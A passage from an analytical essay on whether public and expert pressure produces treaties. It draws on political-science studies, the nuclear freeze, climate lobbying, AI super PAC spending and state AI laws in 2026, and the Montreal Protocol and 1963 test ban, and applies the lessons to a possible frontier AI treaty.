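A much greater danger barely changes this. If the rule would save her from a 1% risk of death, and she valued that protection at $100,000, her $20 would still return less than half a cent. Warnings of catastrophe can therefore persuade people to support a treaty without giving them a selfish reason to work for one.

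Olson recognised exceptions. A group can offer its members something that outsiders don't get, as unions do with insurance, or it can make membership compulsory. One member may also have so much at stake that it pays for everyone. His theory is least able to explain people who give time and money because they think it is right, and campaigns against nuclear weapons have depended on such people.

### A test on 1,779 policy questions

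In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Gilens and Page tried to measure who influences US federal policy. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a specific policy change, and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

The researchers used people with median incomes to represent average citizens, and people at the 90th percentile, with household incomes of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, to represent the affluent. For interest groups, they used *Fortune* magazine's lists of powerful lobbies and added the ten industries that reported spending the most on lobbying. They scored each proposal as ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1), where F is the number of groups in favour and O is the number opposed, counting a group with only a mild preference as half. Because of the logarithms, an eleventh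 group in favour adds less to the score than a second.

They then estimated how strongly each set of preferences predicted policy, first separately and then together:

| Whose preferences | Estimated effect alone | Estimated effect with all three together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens' preferences seemed to affect whether proposals were adopted until the analysis accounted for economic elites and interest groups. With both held neutral, a proposal had about a 30% chance of adoption whether few or many average citizens wanted it. The chance rose from 16% when five interest groups strongly opposed a proposal to 47% when groups strongly favoured it.

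Newspapers reported the study as proof that America was an oligarchy, which Gilens and Page had not claimed. Bashir (2015) reanalysed the data and found two weaknesses. Average and affluent Americans mostly wanted the same things, with a correlation of 0.78 between their preferences even after Gilens and Page had corrected for survey error. The two groups took opposite sides on only 185 questions, and average Americans got their way on 47% of those.

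The overlap also makes it hard to separate the influence of the two groups statistically. Bashir simulated data with the same correlations, in which average citizens had a real effect of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent. The original method still estimated their effect as practically zero in more than 20% of trials. A result of 0.03 is therefore weak evidence that the true effect is close to zero.

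Gilens and Page had anticipated part of this in their article. They defended their position in the *Washington Post* in 2016, arguing that citizens who get what they want only because richer people want it too have no power of their own. The 47% figure doesn't refute that, because average citizens more often preferred the status quo in those disputes, and policy usually stays the same. But this argument doesn't resolve the statistical criticism, because showing that average citizens have no influence would take many more cases in which the two groups clearly disagree.

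The result for interest groups is more reliable. Their positions were almost uncorrelated with those of either average or affluent citizens, so the overlap between the two income groups' preferences does little to distort it. However, interest groups may choose to back proposals that were likely to pass anyway, and all three sets of preferences together explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

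Bashir also points out that an individual business group had about as much influence as an individual mass-membership group, such as a union. Business had more influence overall because the data included more business groups. This imbalance was partly the researchers' choice, but Olson would also have expected it, since he thought the public's main difficulty was getting organised at all.

Even very popular proposals often failed. When at least 80% of average citizens favoured a change, the government adopted it 47% of the time, compared with 52% for changes with the same support among the affluent. Most of these proposals had nothing to do with treaties, which usually face more obstacles. An AI treaty with 80% support might easily fail even if AI companies made no unusual effort to stop it.

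### The nuclear freeze

In the American campaign for a nuclear freeze, a large public did organise. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms-control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Local groups took up the idea, and in June 1982 up to a million people rallied for disarmament in New York. That autumn ten states held referendums on a freeze, and all but Arizona approved it. National polls usually found about 70% in favour.

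The House of Representatives rejected a nuclear freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982 and passed one by 278 to 149 in May 1983. The 1983 resolution urged President Reagan to negotiate a mutual and verifiable freeze, but an amendment would have ended the freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a reasonable time. Later that month the House voted to fund the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. In October the Senate voted 58 to 40 to set a freeze proposal aside. Reagan won 49 states in 1984 against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze, and the United States and the Soviet Union never negotiated one.

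The campaign failed to win the freeze it demanded. Most Americans supported a freeze, but not strongly enough to vote against a president they otherwise liked. Their support also fell sharply when pollsters described a freeze that would leave the Soviet Union ahead or that the Soviets could break in secret.

Others credit the movement with changing Reagan's policy. He came to office as a critic of arms control but opened talks on reducing long-range weapons in June 1982, the month of the New York rally. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argued that public pressure brought the talks forward. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser from 1983, later told the historian Lawrence Wittner that the White House had seen the movement as a threat to its weapons programme and to Reagan's re-election. In 1985 Congress limited the MX to 50 missiles, half the number Reagan wanted.

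There is a good case that the movement influenced the start of the talks, but a weaker one that it influenced the missile treaty of 1987. By then the movement had faded and Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in Moscow. Reagan had also long been horrified by nuclear war, independently of the movement.

The nuclear freeze campaign is poor evidence for corporate power. Weapons manufacturers had an obvious interest in defeating it, but its most important opponent was President Reagan, who said a freeze would lock in Soviet advantages. The campaign does show that free riding can't fully explain public inaction, because hundreds of thousands of people gave their time to it even though they would have benefited from its success without taking part.

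### The Global Climate Coalition

Companies played a more direct part in the American rejection of the Kyoto Protocol. Oil, coal, car and electricity firms and their trade associations founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose mandatory emissions cuts. The coalition publicly questioned the science of climate change, although a 1995 draft of its scientific primer said that the basis of the greenhouse effect "is well established and cannot be denied". In 1997 an allied business group ran a $13 million advertising campaign against the treaty.

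The spending alone doesn't show that the campaign worked. The senators who opposed a Kyoto-style agreement that year also had to consider unions, including the mineworkers, and many represented states that produced coal or cars.

The most direct evidence of influence is a set of State Department briefing notes that Greenpeace obtained through a freedom-of-information request. The notes, written for a meeting with the coalition in June 2001, suggested telling its members that President Bush had rejected Kyoto partly because of their input. Officials like to flatter their visitors, so the notes don't prove that the coalition influenced Bush's decision, but they do show that the administration was listening to the coalition and wanted it to know that.

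Researchers have better estimates of lobbying's effect on a later climate bill, which passed the House in 2009 and died in the Senate. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode used share prices to estimate how much each firm stood to gain or lose, and compared this with its lobbying spending. They estimated that lobbying by all sides reduced the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%. If Kyoto was similar, the companies' lobbying made a difficult vote harder to win, but the treaty might well have failed without it.

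### AI money in the 2026 elections

In the US midterm elections of November 2026, two well-funded networks fought over AI policy through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

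*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic gave money to a related non-profit on condition that none of it be spent on elections, but that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the Public First network.

Estimates of total spending depend on what they include. Stan cites a tracker's total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million, by its own count, and that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. On either count, the supporters of regulation were well funded. A few rich donors who cared a great deal had provided the money that Olson thought a large public would struggle to raise for itself.

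The most expensive contest was the June primary for a Democratic seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's frontier AI law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but his defeat is weak evidence of the power of the industry's money, because Public First outspent Leading the Future and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

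The victory also led some donors to withdraw support from Leading the Future. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million gift after OpenAI employees protested, and that the network's only named Democratic donor said he would not give again.

Leading the Future then became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. One exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, who called her "Data Center Darline", won the seat.

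Graham's defeat supports only limited conclusions. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how Democrats won both houses of Congress in a national swing that also reached places where the AI networks spent little. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes some important results to anger about data centres, but voters who oppose a data centre near their homes may have no view on frontier AI, let alone on a treaty.

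Success rates are no better as a guide. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress and at least 41 won, while Public First backed 17 and 10 won. But Leading the Future mostly chose safe seats, so many of its candidates would have won without help.

The money may still have bought access or made other politicians wary of being targeted as Bores was, but there is no good measure of either effect yet. In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, and he later backed state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

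### The fight over state laws

Companies' main legislative goal has been preemption, a federal law that would override state AI laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise had collapsed the night before and even the moratorium's sponsor, Ted Cruz, then voted to remove it. Governors and attorneys general from both parties had lobbied against it, as had child-safety groups.

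Republican leaders tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*) and failed again. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress had not passed a statute to do so by late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

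The industry says it is concerned about inconsistent regulation. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues that conflicting state rules are hardest on small firms and could lead some to withdraw from certain states. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports his view that the real goal is "a harmonized national approach". His association also estimates that preempting state rules would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but this depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI.

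The terms on offer for preempting state laws have become less favourable to the companies. In June 2026 Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on frontier developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that after the elections Trahan proposed overriding only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the change by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

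Companies have struggled to get preemption through Congress for the same reason their opponents struggle to pass strict rules. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election. Democrats will hold 56 seats there in 2027, so they would need at least four Republicans, and Trump could still veto the bill. This favours whoever is content with existing law. Companies are at a disadvantage where preemption is concerned, because several states already have AI rules. But no treaty limits exist, so opponents of a treaty only have to keep it that way.

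### States that passed frontier AI laws

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI. California did so even though many of the leading developers have their headquarters there, which suggests that concentrated interests do not always win.

The companies defeated the first attempt, a 2024 California bill by Scott Wiener that would have required large developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. The legislature passed the bill, but OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost and did not consider whether people were using them for anything risky.

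A year later Newsom signed a lighter bill by Wiener, which Anthropic had endorsed. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Under the law, a company can still release a model that is dangerous by the standards of its own published plan.

New York's law followed a similar course. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December only after legislators agreed to drop the ban, bring the text closer to California's and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million.

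Other states have had mixed results. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although Schruers's association had asked him to veto it. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing to overturn the original. In Utah, a Republican bill with transparency rules much like California's passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, who wrote the bill, later beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote.

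The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, whom Gilens and Page cite, thought that business groups do best when few people are watching. That fits much of this record. The companies lost the Senate vote on the moratorium, which attracted national attention, but gained a good deal in New York's closing negotiations, which few voters followed. Connecticut is an exception, since few people outside the state were watching that bill. Treaty negotiations last for years and mostly concern technical definitions, so if Schattschneider was right, they would suit the companies well.

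Industry pressure can also change a government's position without deciding the outcome. In 2022 France proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier AI. By late 2023 it had joined Germany and Italy in arguing that the developers should regulate themselves. In between, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million, and its co-founder Cédric O, a former minister, had warned that the Act "could kill Mistral". *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) treats this as an example of industry influence, alongside several broader causes of governments' loss of interest in AI risk. The EU still adopted rules for general-purpose models in 2024.

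### Companies that ask for rules

Leading AI companies now say publicly that they want some regulation. As early as 2023, Altman asked Congress to license powerful models. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed New York's law when Hochul signed it, and several developers joined the voluntary White House Accord in September 2026.

AI companies and their investors are funding both sides of the argument, which weakens the simplest version of the explanation, in which a united industry blocks every rule. The Global Climate Coalition began to divide in a similar way when BP, Shell and Ford left it in the late 1990s. A company that expects to profit from a treaty's rules can also become a useful ally, as DuPont did with the ozone treaty.

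But an endorsement is weak evidence unless the rule would burden the company. The laws in California and New York mostly require large developers to do things they had already volunteered to do, such as publishing safety plans. A company that already does these things loses little by supporting the laws, and may gain if a rival has to catch up or if a mild federal law replaces stricter state ones. Better evidence would be a company's support for a rule that could make it delay or abandon a profitable model. Anthropic came fairly close in 2024, when it said that the benefits of Wiener's first bill probably outweighed its costs, though only after he had amended it to meet several of the company's objections.

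A company might have better reasons to support a treaty than a national law, because a treaty could also bind its foreign competitors. But most corporate lobbying has concerned state and federal rules, because the US government has not proposed a treaty on frontier AI.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is the closest thing to a test of this explanation. During the negotiations, the Biden administration sought exemptions for private companies. The final text lets each country decide whether to apply its obligations directly to private companies or deal with them by other means. That suited American developers, but it doesn't prove that they asked for it. American negotiators also knew that a treaty with direct duties for companies would have little chance of getting 67 votes in the Senate.

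## The case that support does produce treaties

Most of the evidence for the four explanations comes from treaties that failed or that the United States refused to join. But governments have also accepted binding limits that scientists and campaigners demanded, such as those on nuclear tests in the atmosphere and on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons.

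In a careful version of this case, pressure from experts and the public produces a treaty when the limits are narrow, easy to check and not burdensome, and when the leading state gains from them. Support alone would not be enough, so campaigners for an AI treaty would need to find an agreement that meets those conditions as well as win more supporters.

### How experts gain influence

The political scientist Peter Haas gave the best-known account of how experts bring about treaties. In a 1992 article in *International Organization*, he described epistemic communities, which are networks of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence and a policy they want governments to adopt. Chemists who agree that a substance is harmful but disagree about whether to ban it are not an epistemic community in Haas's sense.

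In his account, experts gain influence because officials are uncertain. In Barrett's model, governments know exactly what they would lose and gain from restraint, but officials facing a new technical problem often don't. They ask experts for advice, and that advice shapes how they see their country's interests. If experts in several countries give the same advice, their governments' positions move closer together. Some of the experts then take jobs in ministries and international agencies, where they draft proposals and stay on after the public has lost interest.

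Haas had earlier studied a plan to clean up the Mediterranean and found that governments supported it more strongly where ecologists and marine scientists had gained authority inside the administration. This fits his theory, but a government that already cares about pollution is also more likely to appoint ecologists, so the appointments may partly result from its policy.

The theory also assumes that experts agree on what to do. Karen Litfin, another political scientist, argued in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that many atmospheric scientists avoided recommending policies, and that officials who understood the science chose which findings to stress. If she is right, a few well-placed people who can explain the science to governments may matter more than a large number of signatures.

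### From a hypothesis to the Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) threatened the ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because the chemicals are stable and don't burn. Their stability also lets them reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Chlorine converts ozone to ordinary oxygen without being used up, so one atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules.

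American consumers began to give up spray cans before anyone had measured any loss of ozone, and in 1978 federal regulators banned CFCs from nearly all spray cans. Other propellants were available and often cheaper. Canada, Sweden and Norway introduced similar bans, but the European Community only capped its production capacity well above what its factories were making and required a modest cut in aerosol use.

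When treaty talks began in the early 1980s, each side proposed the policy it had already adopted. The United States and its allies wanted a worldwide ban on CFC aerosols, while the Europeans wanted a cap on CFC production capacity. They could not agree, so the Vienna Convention of March 1985 set no limits on CFCs and committed its members to little more than research and cooperation.

Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. The "ozone hole" alarmed the public, but its cause was still in dispute when governments met in Montreal in September 1987. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the negotiators had deliberately left the hole out of their discussions. Measurements that tied it to chlorine came out about two weeks after the negotiations ended.

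Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It covered five CFCs and three halons, which are related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Industrialised countries had to freeze their CFC consumption at the 1986 level, then cut it by 20% and eventually by 50%. Developing countries with low consumption got ten more years. The protocol needed 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, so no single country could block it. The US Senate approved it by 83 votes to none, and it took effect in January 1989.

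Members also had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty. Later, they had to stop exporting CFCs to those countries and importing products that contained CFCs from them. A country that stayed out therefore lost trade and gained little new market, which removed most of the reward for free riding.

Members agreed to much deeper cuts once the treaty existed. In London in 1990, they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. China and India then joined. In 1992 members moved the deadline for industrialised countries forward to 1996. The protocol lets a qualified majority tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the new limits bind every member without further ratification. In practice members have decided by consensus, but a lone objector knows that the others could outvote it.

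Every UN member state has now joined the Montreal Protocol. A UN scientific assessment published in 2023 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

### What the United States stood to gain

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the US government responded so differently to the two treaties mainly because of what each offered the country. He compared the Environmental Protection Agency's estimates for Montreal with estimates for Kyoto by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

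| Policy | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
| The same CFC cuts by the US alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |
| Kyoto Protocol | $12 billion | $325 billion |

The gap between the two treaties is too large for the problems with these estimates to close it. The estimates used different methods, and most of the Montreal benefit came from preventing skin cancer deaths, many of them far in the future. But Montreal's benefit would still exceed its cost if the estimate were a hundred times too high, and Kyoto's benefit to the United States would still be less than half the cost if the estimate were ten times too low.

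The middle row matters most for the theory of free riding. The United States would have gained by cutting CFCs even if every other country had carried on as before, so Americans could act without trusting other countries to do the same. They had no assurance that they would gain from making Kyoto's emissions cuts alone.

Haas's experts still mattered, because without Molina, Rowland and the scientists who followed them, the agency would have had no benefits to estimate. The experts revealed a large existing national interest, which is easier than persuading a government to act against its interest.

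### DuPont's change of position

DuPont, the American chemical company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, opposed regulation for years. In September 1986 an industry group it belonged to backed international limits, and DuPont followed within days. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in a 1997 article that the company saw a commercial opportunity. CFCs were cheap chemicals that brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and a treaty would create a market for more expensive substitutes that DuPont was well placed to develop.

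The sequence of events only partly supports this. DuPont cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation seemed less likely. In 1986 it endorsed a limit on the growth of CFCs but still opposed deep cuts. After the treaty was signed, three senators asked the company to stop production, and in early March 1988 its chairman replied that the evidence did not justify such drastic reductions. Later that month an international panel organised by NASA reported that ozone was declining well beyond Antarctica, and within days DuPont said it would phase out CFCs.

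Haas attributed the reversal to the science, and one of DuPont's own scientists had worked with the panel. The company also faced a lawsuit by environmentalists that could have forced the United States to regulate CFCs on its own, leaving foreign producers free to sell them. A treaty was better for DuPont than regulation by the United States alone. Profit from substitutes probably made the decision easier in 1988, but it doesn't explain why a company that expected to gain from deep cuts had argued against them three weeks earlier.

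### Fallout and the demand for a test ban

The campaign against nuclear tests began with a measurable danger. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb in the Pacific showered radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the crew died. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear devices in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which built the American bombs, denied that fallout was harmful, though its own studies raised concerns about radioactive strontium-90 in food.

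Strontium-90 behaves like calcium, so it passes from grass to milk and into children's bones. Researchers in St Louis collected thousands of baby teeth and found that their strontium-90 content was rising. The chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against nuclear testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists from 43 countries. In American polls, support for a test ban rose from about 20% in 1954 to 63% in 1957.

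President Eisenhower worried about how nuclear testing looked abroad. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his National Security Council in 1954. But the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon wanted to keep testing, and for several years they supplied most of the advice he heard. In late 1957, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, he created the President's Science Advisory Committee. Its members told him that a test ban would serve American interests and that monitors could check compliance. In 1958 he agreed to talks and a temporary halt to testing.

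Haas's theory describes this part of the story well, since new experts inside the government changed what the president thought was possible. But experts also argued against a treaty. The physicist Edward Teller told successive presidents that the Soviet Union would cheat and that fallout was nothing to fear. Scientists had enough influence to start negotiations, but their disagreements helped prolong them.

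### The argument over inspections

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to police a complete ban on nuclear tests. They concluded that about 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions of one kiloton or more, and 90% of underground explosions of five kilotons or more. Underground tests were harder to identify because they can look like earthquakes on a seismograph. New American data then suggested that the Geneva report had been too optimistic. Burr and Montford note that this conclusion turned out to be wrong, but opponents of a ban used it as an argument for years.

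In the early 1960s the United States asked for 20 inspections a year at the sites of suspicious tremors, enough to check about a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union usually offered three, but in late 1961 it withdrew that offer and insisted that each country rely on its own instruments.

If 20 was a fifth of the tremors, there were about 100. Suppose the Soviet Union hid five tests among them and inspectors chose sites at random. Twenty visits would have given them about a 68% chance of reaching at least one test site, compared with 27% for six visits and 14% for three. Inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but they might also have reached the right place and found nothing.

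The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the two countries closer to nuclear war than they had ever been, and afterwards both leaders wanted to reduce the danger. By the end of the year Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was again offering two or three inspections. The United States lowered its demand to between eight and ten, and President Kennedy was privately willing to accept six or even five. They still could not agree, and in April 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer.

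By then the difference mattered little for detection but was still a large political obstacle. Conservative senators wanted a system that nobody could evade, so neither three inspections nor six would have satisfied them. Khrushchev thought of inspectors as spies and later wrote that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that the Soviet Union had greatly exaggerated how many nuclear weapons it could deliver.

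The solution was to ban only the tests that each side could already detect from outside the other's territory, so that no inspections were needed. The United States had suggested leaving underground tests out of the ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev had refused each time. On 2 July 1963, three weeks after Kennedy called for better relations in a speech at American University, Khrushchev accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and finished the text in ten days.

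Kennedy and Khrushchev also had other reasons to want the treaty. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s and wanted to make them harder to develop, especially for China. Khrushchev was quarrelling with China and needed to spend less on arms. A 1970 essay in The New York Review of Books expressed doubt that public opinion would have produced the treaty without the Cuban crisis and Khrushchev's political desperation. The public had objected to fallout for years while the talks failed to produce a treaty, which supports this doubt.

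### Opinion, mail and the Senate vote

Public support for ending the tests was less steady than campaigners remembered. In July 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, a Gallup poll found that Americans favoured testing by two to one, according to the JFK Library. In Louis Harris's polls, unqualified support for the treaty rose from about half of Americans in July 1963 to about 80% in September. Another survey, in late August, found more than 60% in favour and less than 20% against.

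Letters to Congress, by contrast, reportedly ran about 15 to 1 against the treaty in early August. People who write to a senator are usually those who care most, and at that point the opponents cared more. Kennedy encouraged a citizens' committee, organised by the magazine editor Norman Cousins, to change this. Unions, churches and peace groups joined the campaign, and the mail became more favourable over the following weeks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Test Ban Special* (1963) urged the group's members to call on their senators and write to them.

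Kennedy also had to win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could have defeated the treaty by testifying against it. In April they had argued for energetic testing "in all environments". Kennedy promised them an ambitious underground testing programme, well-funded laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests and better monitoring. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told senators that the ban would slow Soviet progress and "prolong the duration of our technological superiority".

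The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty 16 to 1, though TIME reported that several of the 16 had reserved the right to change their minds. On 24 September the full Senate approved it 80 to 19 (FAS, *Senate Approves Test Ban*, 1963). In his *Statement by the President Following the Senate Vote* (1963), Kennedy took the result as evidence of wide public support.

The result was also close to what officials had predicted on 29 July, before most of the campaign took place. They expected at least 80 votes in favour and a hard core of about 20 against, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Test Ban Treaty*. The campaign may have kept nervous senators from withdrawing their support, which a vote count can't show, but there is little sign that it won over many opponents. The public had more influence on the outcome earlier, when its fear of fallout made atmospheric testing embarrassing for three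 governments.

### Testing after the ban

The treaty sharply reduced radioactive debris in the atmosphere, as parents worried about milk had wanted. It did so even though France and China stayed outside it and together carried out about 70 more atmospheric tests. Burr and Montford call the treaty a significant success for public health.

The treaty did not slow the arms race. The United States carried out 385 weapons tests in the ten years after the treaty, compared with 268 in the ten years before, while the Soviet total fell from 218 to 157. Engineers learned to do underground almost everything they had once thought required open air, including work on missiles that carry several warheads. The New York Review of Books described the treaty as a bonanza for the military and its suppliers, because the Joint Chiefs gave their support in return for more testing.

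The critic also explained that the campaign could not continue because its power had come from fear for children's health, and most supporters left once the milk was safe. The danger of nuclear war remained, but people had found it too vast to imagine and had never responded to it in the same way. Similarly, a treaty that dealt with the most visible harm from AI, such as cyberattacks on hospitals, could reduce the pressure to deal with less visible dangers.

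### The conditions they share, applied to AI

The two treaties dealt with very different problems, but they had several advantages in common.

| Condition | Montreal Protocol | Partial test ban | A cap on frontier AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost or a substitute | Industry could develop other chemicals | Laboratories could test underground | No proven substitute |
| Gain to the leading state | Large even if it acted alone | Helped preserve the American lead | Washington doubts it |
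| Easy verification | Few producers, and traces in the air | Each side could use its own instruments | Possible for very large training runs, with new inspection rights |
| Narrow scope | Eight chemicals | Tests in three environments | Difficult to define |

AI has no substitute comparable to a new refrigerant. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed building systems that explain and predict but don't pursue their own goals. If such systems could do most of what companies want from AI agents, companies would lose much less by giving up the more dangerous kind. Nobody has shown that Bengio's proposed systems can do this, and companies earn more from systems that carry out tasks than from ones that only give advice. Testing and reporting rules come closer to meeting this condition because they let companies keep the product.

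It may be easier to design a treaty that benefits the leading state, since a cap on AI could preserve America's lead much as the test ban did. But the weaker side also has to sign. By 1962 the United States had carried out 89 underground tests and the Soviet Union two, so Khrushchev accepted a disadvantage in the only form of testing that remained legal. He had domestic reasons to do so, and he wanted to isolate his Communist rivals in Beijing. Xi Jinping has no obvious equivalent to these motives. The American and Chinese governments do share an interest in keeping the most dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and criminals, which resembles the American and Soviet interest in preventing other countries from getting the bomb.

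Traces in the air helped to verify both of the older treaties. Aircraft could collect debris from an atmospheric test thousands of kilometres away. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, after which emissions fell. An AI training run leaves no such trace. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) also contrasts AI with the missiles inspected under a 1987 treaty. Inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same by measuring the neutrons it gave off, but no comparable measurement shows whether an AI model will behave dangerously. Inspectors could therefore check a limit on the size of training runs, but not a ban on dangerous models as such.

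Thirteen years passed between the hypothesis that CFCs damage the ozone layer and the Montreal Protocol, and nine between the *Lucky Dragon* incident and the test ban. By that standard, the lack of a frontier AI treaty three years after the Bletchley summit is weak evidence that support won't produce one. But AI may be harder to regulate because, unlike CFCs, it keeps changing, and a definition of frontier AI written in 2023 is already out of date. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, also repeat a warning from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison that AI changes faster than diplomats can negotiate.

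A narrow scope is the condition negotiators can control most directly. They could ban AI from launching nuclear weapons without human approval, or require governments to report serious AI incidents. But a narrow treaty may only shift the activity it prohibits into forms it still allows. After the test ban, weapons laboratories continued testing underground. Similarly, if a treaty capped only the largest training runs, developers could put more effort into making algorithms efficient and improving models after initial training.

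### Shared goals before technical terms

Some advocates of an AI treaty argue that governments can start negotiating even though nobody yet knows exactly what the treaty should say. They say governments first need to agree on a goal, such as preventing anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe, and can settle thresholds and inspections during the talks. Nobody knows in advance what the United States or China would concede, because governments reveal that by bargaining. The advocates contrast nuclear arms control, which had a clear aim, with the pandemic treaty that governments began to discuss in 2021. Supporters of the pandemic treaty wanted many different things from it, and it ended up with few firm obligations.

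The ozone treaty supports their argument. Governments signed the Vienna Convention before agreeing on any limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, and it gave them a forum to negotiate those limits two years later. But governments signed a similar convention on climate in 1992, and the shared goal did not bring the United States into the Kyoto Protocol. In 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to prevent atomic war but could not agree on how.

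The test-ban talks fit the claim least well. All three governments accepted the goal of a complete ban in 1958, then spent nearly five years arguing about its technical terms. They reached agreement only by narrowing the goal enough to avoid the hardest technical question. Verification could not be left until later because it determined which goals were realistic.

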